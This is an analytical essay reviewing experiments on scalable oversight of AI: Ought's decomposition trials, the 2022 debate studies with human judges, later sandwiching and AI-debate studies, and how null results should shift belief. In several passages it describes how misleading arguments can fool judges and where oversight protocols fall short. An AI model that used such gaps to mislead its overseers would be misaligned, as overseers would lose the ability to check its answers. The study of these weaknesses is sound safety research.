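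In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought and by 9.2 with factored decomposition. Subtracting these losses from the ordinary scores gives about 65% for chain of thought and 73% for factored decomposition. This reverses the order of the two methods, which no change of scale could do. On ordinary questions, isolating the subquestions removed useful context, but here it also kept out the user's misleading suggestion. Measuring accuracy only on ordinary questions would not have shown this advantage.

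Developers have long since replaced the models that produced these scores. They now train leading models to reason at length before answering, so a single model already does much of what EleutherAI had to demonstrate with examples. EleutherAI's arithmetic problems would now be more likely to produce a ceiling effect than a floor effect. A new test of decomposition needs harder problems, and decomposition has to outperform a model that already works in steps. The comparisons between single models and teams of agents in 2025 and 2026 start from this point.

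## 2022: one-turn and two-turn debates that did not help human judges

Tests with human judges resumed in 2022. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people about stories they had no time to read and showed them arguments for two competing answers. Their released data cover 1,472 questions, 30 times the number of trees in Ought's 2020 analysis. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate. A follow-up that October added counter-arguments and also found no benefit.

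### Ninety seconds with a 5,000-word story

The debate study used questions that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wrote for *QuALITY*, a test of how well AI models understand long texts. Most of the texts in the study are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. To find questions that skimming can't answer, Pang and colleagues gave five people 45 seconds with the text for each question and gave others unlimited time.

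Each question had four possible answers. For the debates, Parrish and colleagues kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. A wrong answer qualified if at least three of the five hurried readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the people who read the whole text had named it the best wrong answer. They left out questions with no such answer.

Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for the answers assigned to them, without being told which were correct. They supported each argument of up to 500 characters with one to three snippets, which were quotes from the story of up to 250 characters each. Writers earned a bonus for each judge who chose the answer they had defended, 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

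In one question, judges had to choose what showed the humility of a space pilot called Si. The correct answer was that he didn't expect to be treated as a celebrity in the Kudos Room. The wrong answer was his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted genuine passages showing that Si cared little for money or prestige, which a hurried judge could easily take for humility.

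The 194 judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They could read the question and the two answers for as long as they liked, and then had 90 seconds with the story. In one condition they had only the story. In another they also had the snippets from both sides, and clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the text. In the third they had the story, the snippets and the arguments. Three people judged each question in each condition, and nobody judged the same question twice.

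### Snippets helped and arguments did not

Parrish and colleagues gave exact accuracies for three groups of questions, divided by how they had chosen the wrong answer. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had met both tests. The last row of this table is an estimate that assumes the other two groups were the same size.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments | Effect of snippets | Effect of adding arguments |
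|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% | +3.8 | −2.8 |
| Both kinds of reader | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% | +5.3 | −1.6 |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% | +9.8 | −4.6 |
| All questions (estimate) | 67.2% | 73.2% | 70.6% | +6.0 | −2.6 |

Snippets raised accuracy in every group, and adding arguments lowered it slightly in every group.

Floor and ceiling effects can't explain why the arguments failed to help. Guessing would score 50%, and judges with only the story scored about 67%. To estimate the ceiling, Pang and colleagues had three new people read each of 20 texts without a time limit and answer questions about them, 367 in total. The majority answer matched the key 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% of the time on the hard questions. Individual readers in the main data collection had matched it 91.2% of the time, but that figure is somewhat inflated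 because their own answers helped to set the key.

These figures are for questions with four options. The debate study used only two, which makes a question easier, but it kept an especially tempting wrong answer. Nobody tested people who had read the full text on these pairs of answers, so the ceiling is uncertain. If it was about 90%, the judges with snippets could have improved by roughly 17 points.

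The study was also large enough to detect a modest gain. The released data imply at least 4,416 judgements in each condition. If these were all independent, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect between two conditions would be about 2.7 points. The judgements were clustered by judge and by question, and if this halved their effective number, the smallest detectable difference would rise to about 4 points. On the same assumption, the estimated effect of −2.6 points has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points. The result is therefore evidence against even a small gain from adding these arguments to these snippets under these conditions.

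### A control that was also part of the debate

The snippets served as a positive control, a condition that helps and so shows that the experiment could detect an improvement. Parrish and colleagues didn't know beforehand that snippets would help, but the gain of about 6 points is more than four standard errors even if the effective number of judgements was only half the actual number. The experiment should therefore have detected a similar gain from the arguments.

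But the writers chose the snippets as evidence for the answers they were defending, so a judge who saw snippets from both sides was already seeing the evidence from a debate. Choosing which sentences to reveal is the closest equivalent to revealing pixels in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment. If that choice counts as debate, the fair baseline is the story alone, and debate raised accuracy by about 6 points.

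The result for the full package also depends on the choice of baseline. In all three groups of questions, judges who had the story, the snippets and the arguments did better than judges who had only the story, by an estimated 3.4 points overall. That is close to the smallest difference the study could reliably detect. The data show that written arguments added nothing to the snippets their writers had picked, which is a narrower finding than the title's claim that debate did not help.

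Another condition, in which a person with no answer to defend or a search program chose the same number of quotes, could have shown how much of the snippet gain came from the contest between the writers. If judges had done equally well with those quotes, the gain would have come from not having to search a long story. If they had done worse, the contest would have contributed to it.

The snippets left out much that the arguments could have added. Pang and colleagues gave AI models of the time excerpts of about 300 words, selected for their similarity to the correct answer. The best model still scored 78.3%, about 15 points below people who had read the whole text. People who read the full texts judged that 81% of the hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context. Three snippets of 250 characters contain less than that, and a good argument might have explained how the quotes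 fitted into the rest of the story.

### Did the judges read the arguments?

Two 500-character arguments together contain about 170 words, which take roughly 40 seconds to read. Yet the median judge spent 57 seconds on a question with arguments and 54 seconds on one without. Many judges must have skimmed the arguments, skipped them, or read them instead of the story.

Of 91 judges surveyed, 51 said they had used the arguments, and 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them after being misled. The remaining answers were unclear. Judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them. This makes it less likely that the arguments would have helped if everyone had read them, although people who choose to read arguments may differ from those who don't.

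The pay also encouraged speed. Judges received 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer. Parrish and colleagues estimated that someone with 65% accuracy would earn $16.40 an hour, or about 14 cents every 30 seconds. For a judge with more questions waiting, another 30 seconds on a question was financially worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by about 34 percentage points.

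A longer time limit alone might not have changed this. In pilot rounds, accuracy was almost the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and extra time helped most when judges had only the story. Parrish and colleagues concluded that lack of reading time probably wasn't the main reason for the result with arguments. But people who are paid to hurry may not use the extra time, and two minutes is far less than the roughly 20 needed to read the story.

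About one task in ten was an attention check with an easy answer. In the conditions with snippets, for example, the wrong answer came with evidence taken from a different question. The median judge got 88.9% of the checks right, so judges were paying some attention and could evidently reject plainly irrelevant evidence. They found the real arguments harder to dismiss. They also tended to choose answers with longer arguments and more snippets, although correct arguments were not significantly longer than wrong ones.

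### Adding a second turn

The two arguments in the first study were written independently, so neither writer could point out flaws in the other's case. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need such replies to work. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by hiring new writers to answer the existing arguments.

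One question was about the main concern of an alien ship carrying human passengers. The correct answer was delivering them unharmed to its master, and the wrong answer was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The counter-argument to the correct answer was that it was deceptive and that the masters were probably bounty hunters. The counter-argument to the wrong answer was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which a judge could check by searching the text.

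The researchers also addressed the hurried judging. They recruited 32 freelancers, tested them in a pilot and kept the 16 who did best. In the pilot, these 16 spent a median of 73 seconds on the opening material, before they had access to the story. That is longer than the median judge in the first study spent on the whole task. In the main experiment they had up to five minutes for each judgement.

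Each judge answered a question twice, after the opening round and after the counter-arguments. The comparison condition had the story and snippets but no arguments. Judges answered on a seven-point slider and could abstain by choosing the middle position. Under the "simple" incentive, abstaining paid best for anyone less than 60% sure. The researchers found the judges overconfident and later raised this threshold to 75%.

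| Incentive and judgement | Correct, without arguments | Correct, with arguments | Abstained, without arguments | Abstained, with arguments | Accuracy when answering, without arguments | Accuracy when answering, with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, first | 74.8% | 72.8% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 81.4% | 78.1% |
| Simple, second | 74.8% | 72.2% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 81.0% | 77.7% |
| Stricter, first | 63.3% | 60.6% | 23.0% | 26.1% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
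| Stricter, second | 66.7% | 64.7% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 83.0% | 82.9% |

Under the simple incentive, judges with arguments were slightly less accurate at both stages. Under the stricter one, they were about equally accurate when they answered but abstained a little more often. None of the accuracy differences was statistically significant.

The counter-arguments had almost no visible effect. Under the simple incentive, the share of correct answers fell from 72.8% to 72.2% after judges read them. Under the stricter incentive, it rose by 4.1 points, but it also rose by 3.4 points among judgements made without arguments, so most of the rise must have another cause, such as the extra time. Judges also committed to an answer before they saw the counter-arguments, which may have made them reluctant to change it. A separate group that read both rounds before answering would have avoided this problem.

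Poor writing is unlikely to explain why the debates did not help judges. The researchers read four of the stories and rated the arguments and counter-arguments for them on a ten-point scale. The averages for correct and wrong answers were all between 7.1 and 7.9. About 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85% of those for wrong ones, clearly responded to the opposing argument.

### A small panel of judges

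The follow-up left less room for improvement than the first study. Its judges were right about 81% of the time without arguments, so a ceiling of 90% would leave about 9 points to gain. A ceiling therefore can't fully explain why the debates didn't help, but a protocol would have had to close nearly half of that 9-point gap to gain 4 points.

Low power is a more serious problem. The reported statistics imply that the analysis included 13 of the 16 judges. With 13 judges, a study has 80% power only if the average gain is at least about 0.85 times the standard deviation of the individual gains. If each judge had answered 100 questions in each condition, chance alone would make this standard deviation about 5.7 points, so the minimum detectable gain would be about 5 points. With 50 questions per condition, the minimum would be about 7 points. Both minimums would be higher if arguments helped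 some judges and misled others.

Under the more favourable of these assumptions, the results for first judgements are compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 points to no effect with the simple incentive, and from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 3 with the stricter one. The study therefore gives some evidence against a large benefit, but it can't rule out a small one.

The follow-up also had no condition with the story alone. Parrish and colleagues left this out because their first study had already shown that snippets help. The follow-up therefore had no positive control of its own, and its only baseline again contained quotes that the opposing writers had chosen. The first study's control doesn't necessarily apply here, because careful judges with five minutes might have found the important passages without help.

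Parrish and colleagues suggested that arguments may do more harm when little is at stake, because the small loss under the simple incentive disappeared under the stricter one. The data don't establish this, because the loss was not significant and their test showed no reliable sign that the effect of arguments depended on the incentive. The stricter incentive also came later, when the judges had more practice.

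### How researchers read the results

Both titles state without qualification that debate does not help with such questions. Parrish and colleagues are much more cautious in the first paper's discussion, where they call the study "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness of such a set-up". The second paper concludes that debate is not a helpful format for reading comprehension, but allows that it may help elsewhere, such as with highly technical tasks. The conclusion about reading comprehension is too broad for a study of 13 judges and one round of replies, though the larger first study gives it some support.

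Samuel Bowman, the senior researcher on both studies, announced the first in April 2022. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) called the result "a very slight update" towards the view that debate is hard to use in practice. He explained that skilled people had written the arguments because AI models of the time handled long texts poorly. If debate had little value even with good human writers, there would be less reason to train models to debate.

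In the comments, Beth Barnes described her own experiments with debates about a short story. She had concluded that debate would not work reliably for questions about what a text implies, because human debaters often can't say which words gave them an impression. Evidence can also be spread across many weak quotes, and then the honest debater has to judge how much they add up to. Barnes guessed that Bowman's group was limited instead by the small number of turns.

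Her explanation may fit these experiments better than she thought. When Pang and colleagues classified 500 of their questions, they found that about 28% required interpretation or an understanding of symbolism. In the follow-up, the researchers who rated the arguments noticed that questions about things like a story's mood seemed debatable, with one answer only somewhat better than the other. Such questions make debate harder and also lower the ceiling.

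A commenter, TLW, raised a similar objection, asking whether good arguments for several answers meant that the question was bad. Bowman replied that in most cases one argument was quite misleading, and that people with unlimited time and no arguments answered about 90% of the questions correctly. This is a good reply for the set as a whole, but it doesn't rule out a minority of doubtful questions.

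Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, welcomed the result as a foundation for testing more sophisticated protocols. He strongly suspected that debates with many turns could handle these questions, though they might need to be quite complicated. If they couldn't, he wrote, it would be "a pretty significant update" about debate or the nature of human reasoning.

The follow-up hardly tested that prediction, because it added only one written reply to each argument and the judges could not ask questions or direct the debate towards the point that confused them. When another commenter, A Ray, asked where one-turn debate might still work, Bowman suggested only fairly simple questions, where a writer can set out the whole argument and any flaw is easy to see. He expected debates with several turns to be more forgiving, especially if the judge had some influence over them.

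After the second negative result, Bowman wrote that his group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not about using it for this task with such tight limits on time and discussion. The group planned to try other settings more quickly and drop those that failed. In later reading comprehension experiments, the judge saw none of the story except short quotes that the debaters chose to reveal.

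## 2020 to 2022: the dispute over what failed experiments show

Bowman's group stayed broadly optimistic about debate after it did not help in two experiments. Supporters of decomposition had reacted similarly to Ought's results, while some critics thought the failures confirmed what anyone who had worked in a company already knew. The two sides largely agreed about what had happened but disagreed about how likely the same failures would have been if decomposition worked.

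### What Ought's silence implied

Around 2023, Wei Dai commented on Owain Evans's announcement of the 2020 results and asked what Ought's silence about its planned follow-up experiments implied for alignment methods based on factored cognition.

Ought had stopped running experiments and turned to building software, so the lack of published results is better evidence about its priorities than about decomposition, although disappointing results may have been one reason for the change. If Ought had run the experiments and published nothing, that would suggest they had gone badly, because researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures.

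In a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought said that choosing the right task for its early experiments had felt about as hard as choosing the right protocol. It had considered essays, SAT questions, film reviews and forecasting questions. When an experiment failed, Ought could not tell whether the protocol didn't work or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. It called its findings "brittle" and suspected that many alignment researchers underrate how hard it is to choose a task.

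### Wentworth's case against decomposition

That summer, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth published a much harsher assessment. He called it a rant and warned that it expressed his intuitions, which were less kind than his considered opinions. He mainly criticised the idealised form of amplification, which he called "The Infinite Bureaucracy": an endless tree of people who each have little time for a problem but can delegate parts of it. He argued that real bureaucracies also consist mostly of decent people trying to help, and that they perform badly because coordination and good interfaces between people are scarce.

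Wentworth cited Relay, Ought's experiment with ten-minute programming turns, as confirmation. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that players kept repeating one another's work. Eventually, the participant said, one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched Ought's published account. The two do agree about the notes, but the players solved only four problems, one of them through three people building on each other's work. And any problem that one player solved alone in a single turn was too easy, for that player, to reveal anything about splitting it up.

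Wentworth relied much more on everyday experience. A business owner who needs a contract knows what it should achieve but not the law, while a lawyer knows the law but not the business. Wentworth expected the two of them to write a worse contract than an owner who was also a legal expert, and he had seen the same thing happen with product designers and engineers. This is plausible, but it compares the pair with the best attainable result, not with an unaided worker. Most owners would surely write a worse contract without the lawyer. His examples show that divided work falls short of the best attainable result, but it could still be much better than what one person would produce unaided.

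Wei Dai objected that intuitions about existing institutions may not apply to a tree made of copies of one person. Economic theories of why organisations are inefficient assume that their members have different interests, which the copies would not. Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still struggle to work out who should do what. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who were not competing for credit, and they had plenty of coordination problems. Wei Dai was sceptical of the endless tree for other reasons, but he thought Wentworth had not explained why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not overcome such problems.

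Another commenter pointed out that companies keep hiring as they grow, and that nearly all the startups funded by Y Combinator that were sold or went public for over $100 million had more than 100 employees. Wentworth replied that 100 people get more done in a month than one person because they work 100 times the hours. The question for decomposition is whether they can still get more done when each person has only a small, simple task.

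Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agreed with Wentworth. In his experience, a team of ten could design a better product than any one member could, but only because they constantly explained things to each other and ended up with overlapping knowledge of the whole project. He expected the project to collapse if 100 people, each spending a tenth of the time, replaced them. An experiment could test this by keeping the total hours fixed and varying the number of people.

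Wentworth also set a higher standard than most experiments do. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems well, but argued that a single subproblem people can't divide could ruin an attempt to align AI this way. If the work involved 100 subproblems and people had an independent 99% chance of dividing each one, they would divide all 100 only 37% of the time. By this standard, a modest average gain in an experiment would not be reassuring.

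### A failure that a supporter had predicted

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, was more hopeful than Wentworth but had also expected Relay to go badly. Before anyone played, he wrote that solving one hard problem in ten-minute turns seemed nearly impossible. He predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone, or over 250 hours of work split among 1,500 people. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, perhaps because the fifth player would ignore the earlier notes and work out the answer.

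Shah quoted this forecast in 2022 to show that people could expect the failure and still believe in decomposition. The forecast is good evidence of that, but it is hard to score against the results. Ought's organisers thought most Relay problems would take one person 20 to 90 minutes, so the 45-minute case is the relevant one, and Shah gave no figure for it.

He based his hopes on differences between AI systems and human organisations. Copies of one model would have less office politics, and developers would have to work out a sophisticated way of cooperating only once, instead of teaching it to every new employee. AI systems could also operate at a different scale. After 100 rounds of amplification in which each agent asks two subquestions, the model would approximate a tree of 2^100 agents, or about 10^30.

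Wentworth accepted the point about teaching a protocol once, but said that testing such protocols on people should then be a high priority. He rejected the argument from scale because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and one could defend any idea by suggesting that the trend might reverse at some enormous size.

In an earlier exchange, Rafael Harth, who had written a series of posts on the theory of factored cognition, asked Shah about experiments with people. Harth observed that, on Shah's view, amplification might work even if nobody could ever show a group solving the hardest exercise in a textbook its members had not read. Shah agreed. He didn't expect a small group to manage this without extra tricks. He didn't think Ought had expected it either, because Ought had discussed from early on automating parts of the work to make larger trees possible. He thought Ought had chosen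 tests whose success would help make the case for safety but whose failure would not rule out factored cognition.

### How far a null result should move belief

A failure counts against a method only if it is more likely when the method is useless than when the method works. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The odds that the method is useless after the failure equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

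Suppose a null result has a probability of 0.90 if the method is useless and 0.85 if it works. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so a person who thought the method had a 50% chance of working should now think it has a 49% chance. If the probabilities are instead 0.95 and 0.20, the ratio is 4.75 and the same person should drop to 17%. A useless method would nearly always fail either test, but the second null result is stronger evidence against the method because a working method would usually have passed that test.

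Statistical power determines the second probability. At the usual significance threshold, a useless method produces a null result about 95% of the time. A method that works produces one with a probability of one minus the power. Power depends on the size of the gain, so "works" must mean a gain of some stated size. The table is for a protocol that adds 0.5 to every worker's log-odds of success, tested with 250 questions per group. Its last row is for questions that nobody can solve with or without the protocol.

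| Baseline | With the protocol | Power | Likelihood ratio of a null result | Belief that the protocol works, down from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 79% | 4.6 | 18% |
| 95% | 96.9% | 19% | 1.2 | 46% |
| 2% | 3.3% | 14% | 1.1 | 47% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 50% |

A small sample can hide a real difference, just as a ceiling or floor can. If the two depths in Ought's 2020 experiment disagreed on 20% of its 49 claims, the experiment had about a 12% chance of detecting a 5-point advantage for the deeper trees. A null result would then be only 1.08 times as likely if there were no advantage as if there were one of that size. The larger of the two 2022 debate studies had about an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gain, even after allowing for repeated judgements, so its null result is almost five times as likely if there was no gain as if there was one of that size.

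### Applying the same test to both sides

Shah believed Ought had chosen tests whose success would be informative, which is a reasonable strategy. For example, if a task is so hard that a working method has a 15% chance of success and a useless one has a 1% chance, success would multiply the odds that the method works by 15, raising the probability from 50% to 94%. Failure would divide the odds by only 1.16, lowering the probability from 50% to 46%.

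But the failure does lower confidence, and a defender whose confidence would have risen after a success can't consistently say that the failure isn't evidence. Ten independent failures on tasks like this would have a combined ratio of about 4.6, almost the same as one failure on a well-designed test. If all ten had the same cause, such as untrained participants, they would be much weaker evidence.

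A defender who blames the task after every failure implies that the method would have failed on all of those tasks even if it works. That may be true of each task, but a claim compatible with every result is untestable. In 2019, Stuhlmüller hoped for fairly conclusive evidence within about a year. Anyone who shared that hope gave success a substantial probability, and should have become less confident when the year passed without it. Those who believe that only an enormous tree can succeed have a more consistent excuse for the human experiments, but they need to name a feasible experiment that could prove them wrong.

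Critics make the opposite mistake when they count scores near the floor as refutations. It takes about 27 independent null results with a ratio of 1.06 to equal one with a ratio of 4.75, so a long list of failed experiments can provide very little evidence. Wentworth had expected Ought's experiments to fail completely, and recalled saying so to Paul Christiano in 2019. A correct prediction supports his view only to the extent that people who disagreed with him predicted something else, and Shah had also expected serious trouble. The 41-player chain in Relay gives critics a better argument than Relay's overall score, because those players had plenty of time and still failed.

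The same reasoning applies to evidence from companies. Wentworth argued that existing institutions provide far more evidence than any experiment, at far lower cost. But if companies would have coordination problems whether or not copies of a single model could divide work well, then those problems have a likelihood ratio near 1, no matter how many companies one observes. His example of startups with shared goals is more relevant because it removes one of the differences that Wei Dai and Shah relied on, but it doesn't settle whether a carefully designed protocol would help.

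### Assay sensitivity

Medical researchers use the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or useless one. The concept is central to E10, an international guideline on choosing control groups that the US drug regulator, the FDA, published in 2001. The European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials* lists it as the current version.

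When a trial finds that one treatment is better than another, that finding shows that the trial had assay sensitivity. A trial that looks for a difference and finds none usually provides no such proof, according to the guideline. Turner and Tramèr explain in *Is It Always Unethical to Use a Placebo in a Clinical Trial?* that drugs that doctors regard as proven often fail to beat a placebo in later trials. They attribute these failures to the trials' lack of sensitivity, and add that few people appreciate how common such failures are because journals favour positive results.

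The usual remedy is a trial with three groups, in which some patients receive the new drug, some a placebo and some an established drug. The established drug is the positive control. If it beats the placebo and the new drug doesn't, the result counts against the new drug. If neither beats the placebo, the trial may have been unable to detect an effective drug.

In a reading comprehension experiment, a positive control could be a group of judges who receive the decisive passage from the story. A group of programmers working alone without interruption could have served the same purpose in Relay, but the experiment had no such group.

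The control should produce an improvement about as large as the gain researchers hope to find. Suppose baseline accuracy is 50%, each group answers 100 questions, and the control raises accuracy to 80%. The study would detect that improvement more than 99% of the time but would detect a 5-point gain from the protocol only about 11% of the time, so the control could succeed even though the study would probably miss the smaller gain.

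Researchers also can't safely rely on a control from an earlier study. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on trials of drugs that prevent migraine, warns that an established drug may not have its original effect in every new group of patients. The same risk applies to the second debate study, which relied on the first study's finding that quotes helped judges.

Even a successful positive control doesn't show that the protocol was tested fairly. The FDA guideline warns that a drug may appear weaker because it was given at too low a dose. Testing a relay on a group of strangers making their first attempt may understate its effectiveness in the same way.

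*Designing and conducting proof-of-concept chronic pain analgesic clinical trials* recommends ways to avoid missing a useful painkiller in an early trial, such as testing the highest dose patients can tolerate, measuring pain more consistently and recruiting patients with one specific condition. Researchers studying decomposition could similarly train participants thoroughly, use judges who agree with one another and choose questions of a single kind. A failure under these conditions would be harder to blame on the experiment's design, though a success might not extend to other kinds of question.

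### Ruling out a gain worth having

With a sensitive enough experiment, researchers can test whether the protocol produces a gain large enough to matter. They first choose the smallest gain worth having, then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out differences at least that large in either direction. If they only want to show that the protocol isn't worth using, they need to rule out only gains of at least that size.

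Two hypothetical studies both measure a gain of 1 point, when the smallest worthwhile gain is 5. In the first, the data are compatible with gains from −1 to 3 points, which rules out a worthwhile gain. In the second, the data are compatible with gains from −9 to 11, which rules out very little. Neither gain is statistically significant, so a report that mentioned only significance would make the two studies look the same.

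Medical researchers have often mistaken a failure to find a difference for evidence of equivalence. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* describes a review of 88 papers from 1992 to 1996 that claimed two treatments were equivalent. In 67% of them, the claim rested on a failed attempt to show that one treatment was better. Only 23% had set a limit for what counted as equivalent and confirmed equivalence with a suitable test.

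Ruling out a gain takes many questions. If the baseline is 70% and the protocol has no effect, an experiment needs about 1,040 questions per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point gain. If the protocol adds 2 points, the experiment needs about 2,800 per group, because the true gain is closer to 5 points. Ruling out a 2-point gain when the protocol has no effect takes about 6,500 per group.

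The larger debate study meets this standard under its own conditions, since its margin of error rules out a gain of even 1 point from adding arguments. Ought's comparison of tree depths could not rule out a gain of 10 points.

An equivalence test doesn't fix a ceiling effect. If the baseline is 95% and the best attainable score is 97%, no protocol can gain more than 2 points, so a large enough study would rule out a 5-point gain even for a perfect protocol. The tasks must leave room for a gain larger than the one the test is meant to rule out.

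The choice of limit depends on what the protocol is for. A 2-point gain may not justify a tree that takes five hours to produce each answer, but it could if each remaining error does serious harm. Researchers who choose the limit after seeing the results can make almost any study support their view.

### Agreeing in advance what failure means

One commenter on Wentworth's post complained that the two sides could trade real-world examples for and against decomposition forever. They were more interested in how alignment researchers should update their beliefs as results came in, and asked what preregistration would look like in the field, how researchers could keep a shared memory of past results, and when more structure would start to hinder research. Wentworth replied that a field would progress far more slowly if it did not use existing real-world examples as its main evidence.

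Agreed rules are still needed despite his reply, because both sides were already interpreting the same companies and the same relay in opposite ways. Ought had recommended preregistering the analysis. Preregistering a failure condition goes further, because researchers must state in advance which result would count against the method. Researchers running early painkiller trials do something similar when they treat a negative result as a decision not to proceed to larger trials.

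For a study in which the smallest gain worth having is 5 points, the two sides could agree on these readings:

| Positive control | Gains from the protocol compatible with the data | Agreed reading |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | Include zero | The experiment was not sensitive enough |
| Clear improvement | All below 5 points | No worthwhile gain on these tasks |
| Clear improvement | Include both zero and 5 points | Inconclusive, so collect more data |
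| Either | All above zero, including 5 points | A real gain that may or may not be worthwhile |
| Either | All above 5 points | A worthwhile gain |

The positive control doesn't matter in the last two rows, because finding a gain already shows that the experiment could detect one.

The plan also has to specify how to score unfinished trees. Each side should write down the probability it gives to each outcome. Shah's forecast for the 45-minute problem would have been much more useful if it had included a number, as would Wentworth's expectation of complete failure if he had defined failure. If both sides give similar probabilities, they can tell before spending any money that the experiment won't settle their disagreement, and look for a task on which their predictions differ.

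Finally, the two sides need to agree on how much practice participants get and how many times the designers may revise the protocol before the main test. Relay's players were still learning how to leave useful notes when most of them stopped, so applying a failure condition to their first few turns would have been unfair. After the agreed practice and revisions, though, a defender could no longer blame a failure on inexperience.

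## From 2022: experiments that create a gap between judge and expert

A failure condition is only useful if the tasks leave room for improvement. From 2022, researchers began to choose or alter tasks so that the judge would do badly alone but an expert, someone with more skill or information, would do well. They then tested how close a protocol could bring the judge's performance to the expert's.

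### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021 under the name "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only check the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on a great deal of both medical research and nonsense. The non-experts' unaided score is the baseline, and the experts' score is roughly the best achievable result.

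*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a very simple protocol. Participants could chat with a model however they liked but couldn't retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Five people answered 100 exam questions from MMLU. Another five answered 100 questions from QuALITY, the reading comprehension test used in the 2022 debate studies, with five minutes per question. With the model's help, participants scored up to 36 points higher than they did alone and about 10 points higher than the model did alone.

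The 10-point lead over the model is the more interesting result. A participant who knew nothing could greatly improve on their unaided score by copying every answer from the model, but they would only match it. Participants had to catch some of the model's mistakes to beat it.

Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group for scoring too well without the model. On MMLU this person scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other four. On QuALITY the figures were 89% and 49%. Both also beat the model, so they did not meet the sandwiching condition that the model be more capable than the unaided participant. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 62% and 57%. Excluding people for high unaided scores can make the baseline too low, because some of them were lucky. That is unlikely to matter much here, since luck on 100 questions typically moves a score by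 about 5 points and these two people were 27 and 40 points ahead. The exclusions do, however, limit the result to people who need the model's help.

### Hiding the text

A simpler way to create a gap is to withhold information from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) did this with science fiction stories from QuALITY. Most of the 19 participants were on New York University's debate team. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, up to 250 characters per debater per round.

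The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. The judge received a small penalty for each extra round, because an endless debate would eventually reveal the whole story and close the gap. The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story.

The comparison condition was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who has a 50% chance of being assigned to defend the wrong answer. A judge who always believes the consultant is therefore right half the time.

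*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI models as debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one it rated most persuasive. The judges were 21 trained people in one experiment and AI models in another.

| Experiment | Unaided judge | Consultancy | Debate | Expert with the full text |
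|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | about 50% (assumed) | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimated) |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters, human judges | about 50% (assumed) | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimated) |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (borrowed) |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters and judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Several of these reference points are less certain than the debate scores. Michael and colleagues did not measure unaided accuracy, but in 91% of debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%, so 50% is a fair assumption. They estimated the expert score by asking debaters whether the answer key was right. The debaters considered about 10% of the questions completely ambiguous and about 3% wrongly marked.

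In the other study, the 60% for unaided people came from 24 separate questions that the researchers asked after the main test of 47. The 89% came from the original QuALITY readers on a broader set of hard questions. Khan and colleagues expected experts to score above 89% on the study's questions, which were more carefully filtered.

The 10-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but with 154 debates and 96 consultancies the study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more, so the true advantage may well be smaller. The researchers also added consultancy four months after the first debates, so the two conditions had somewhat different participants. The advantage of debate in the second study is better established, because Khan and colleagues found it with human judges, with several AI judges and in all their preliminary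 experiments that included both conditions.

Accuracy may also make consultancy look better than it was. Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities and scored them with a logarithmic rule that penalizes confident mistakes. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, even though they chose the right answer in 74% of the consultancies. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, which is better than the consultancy average.

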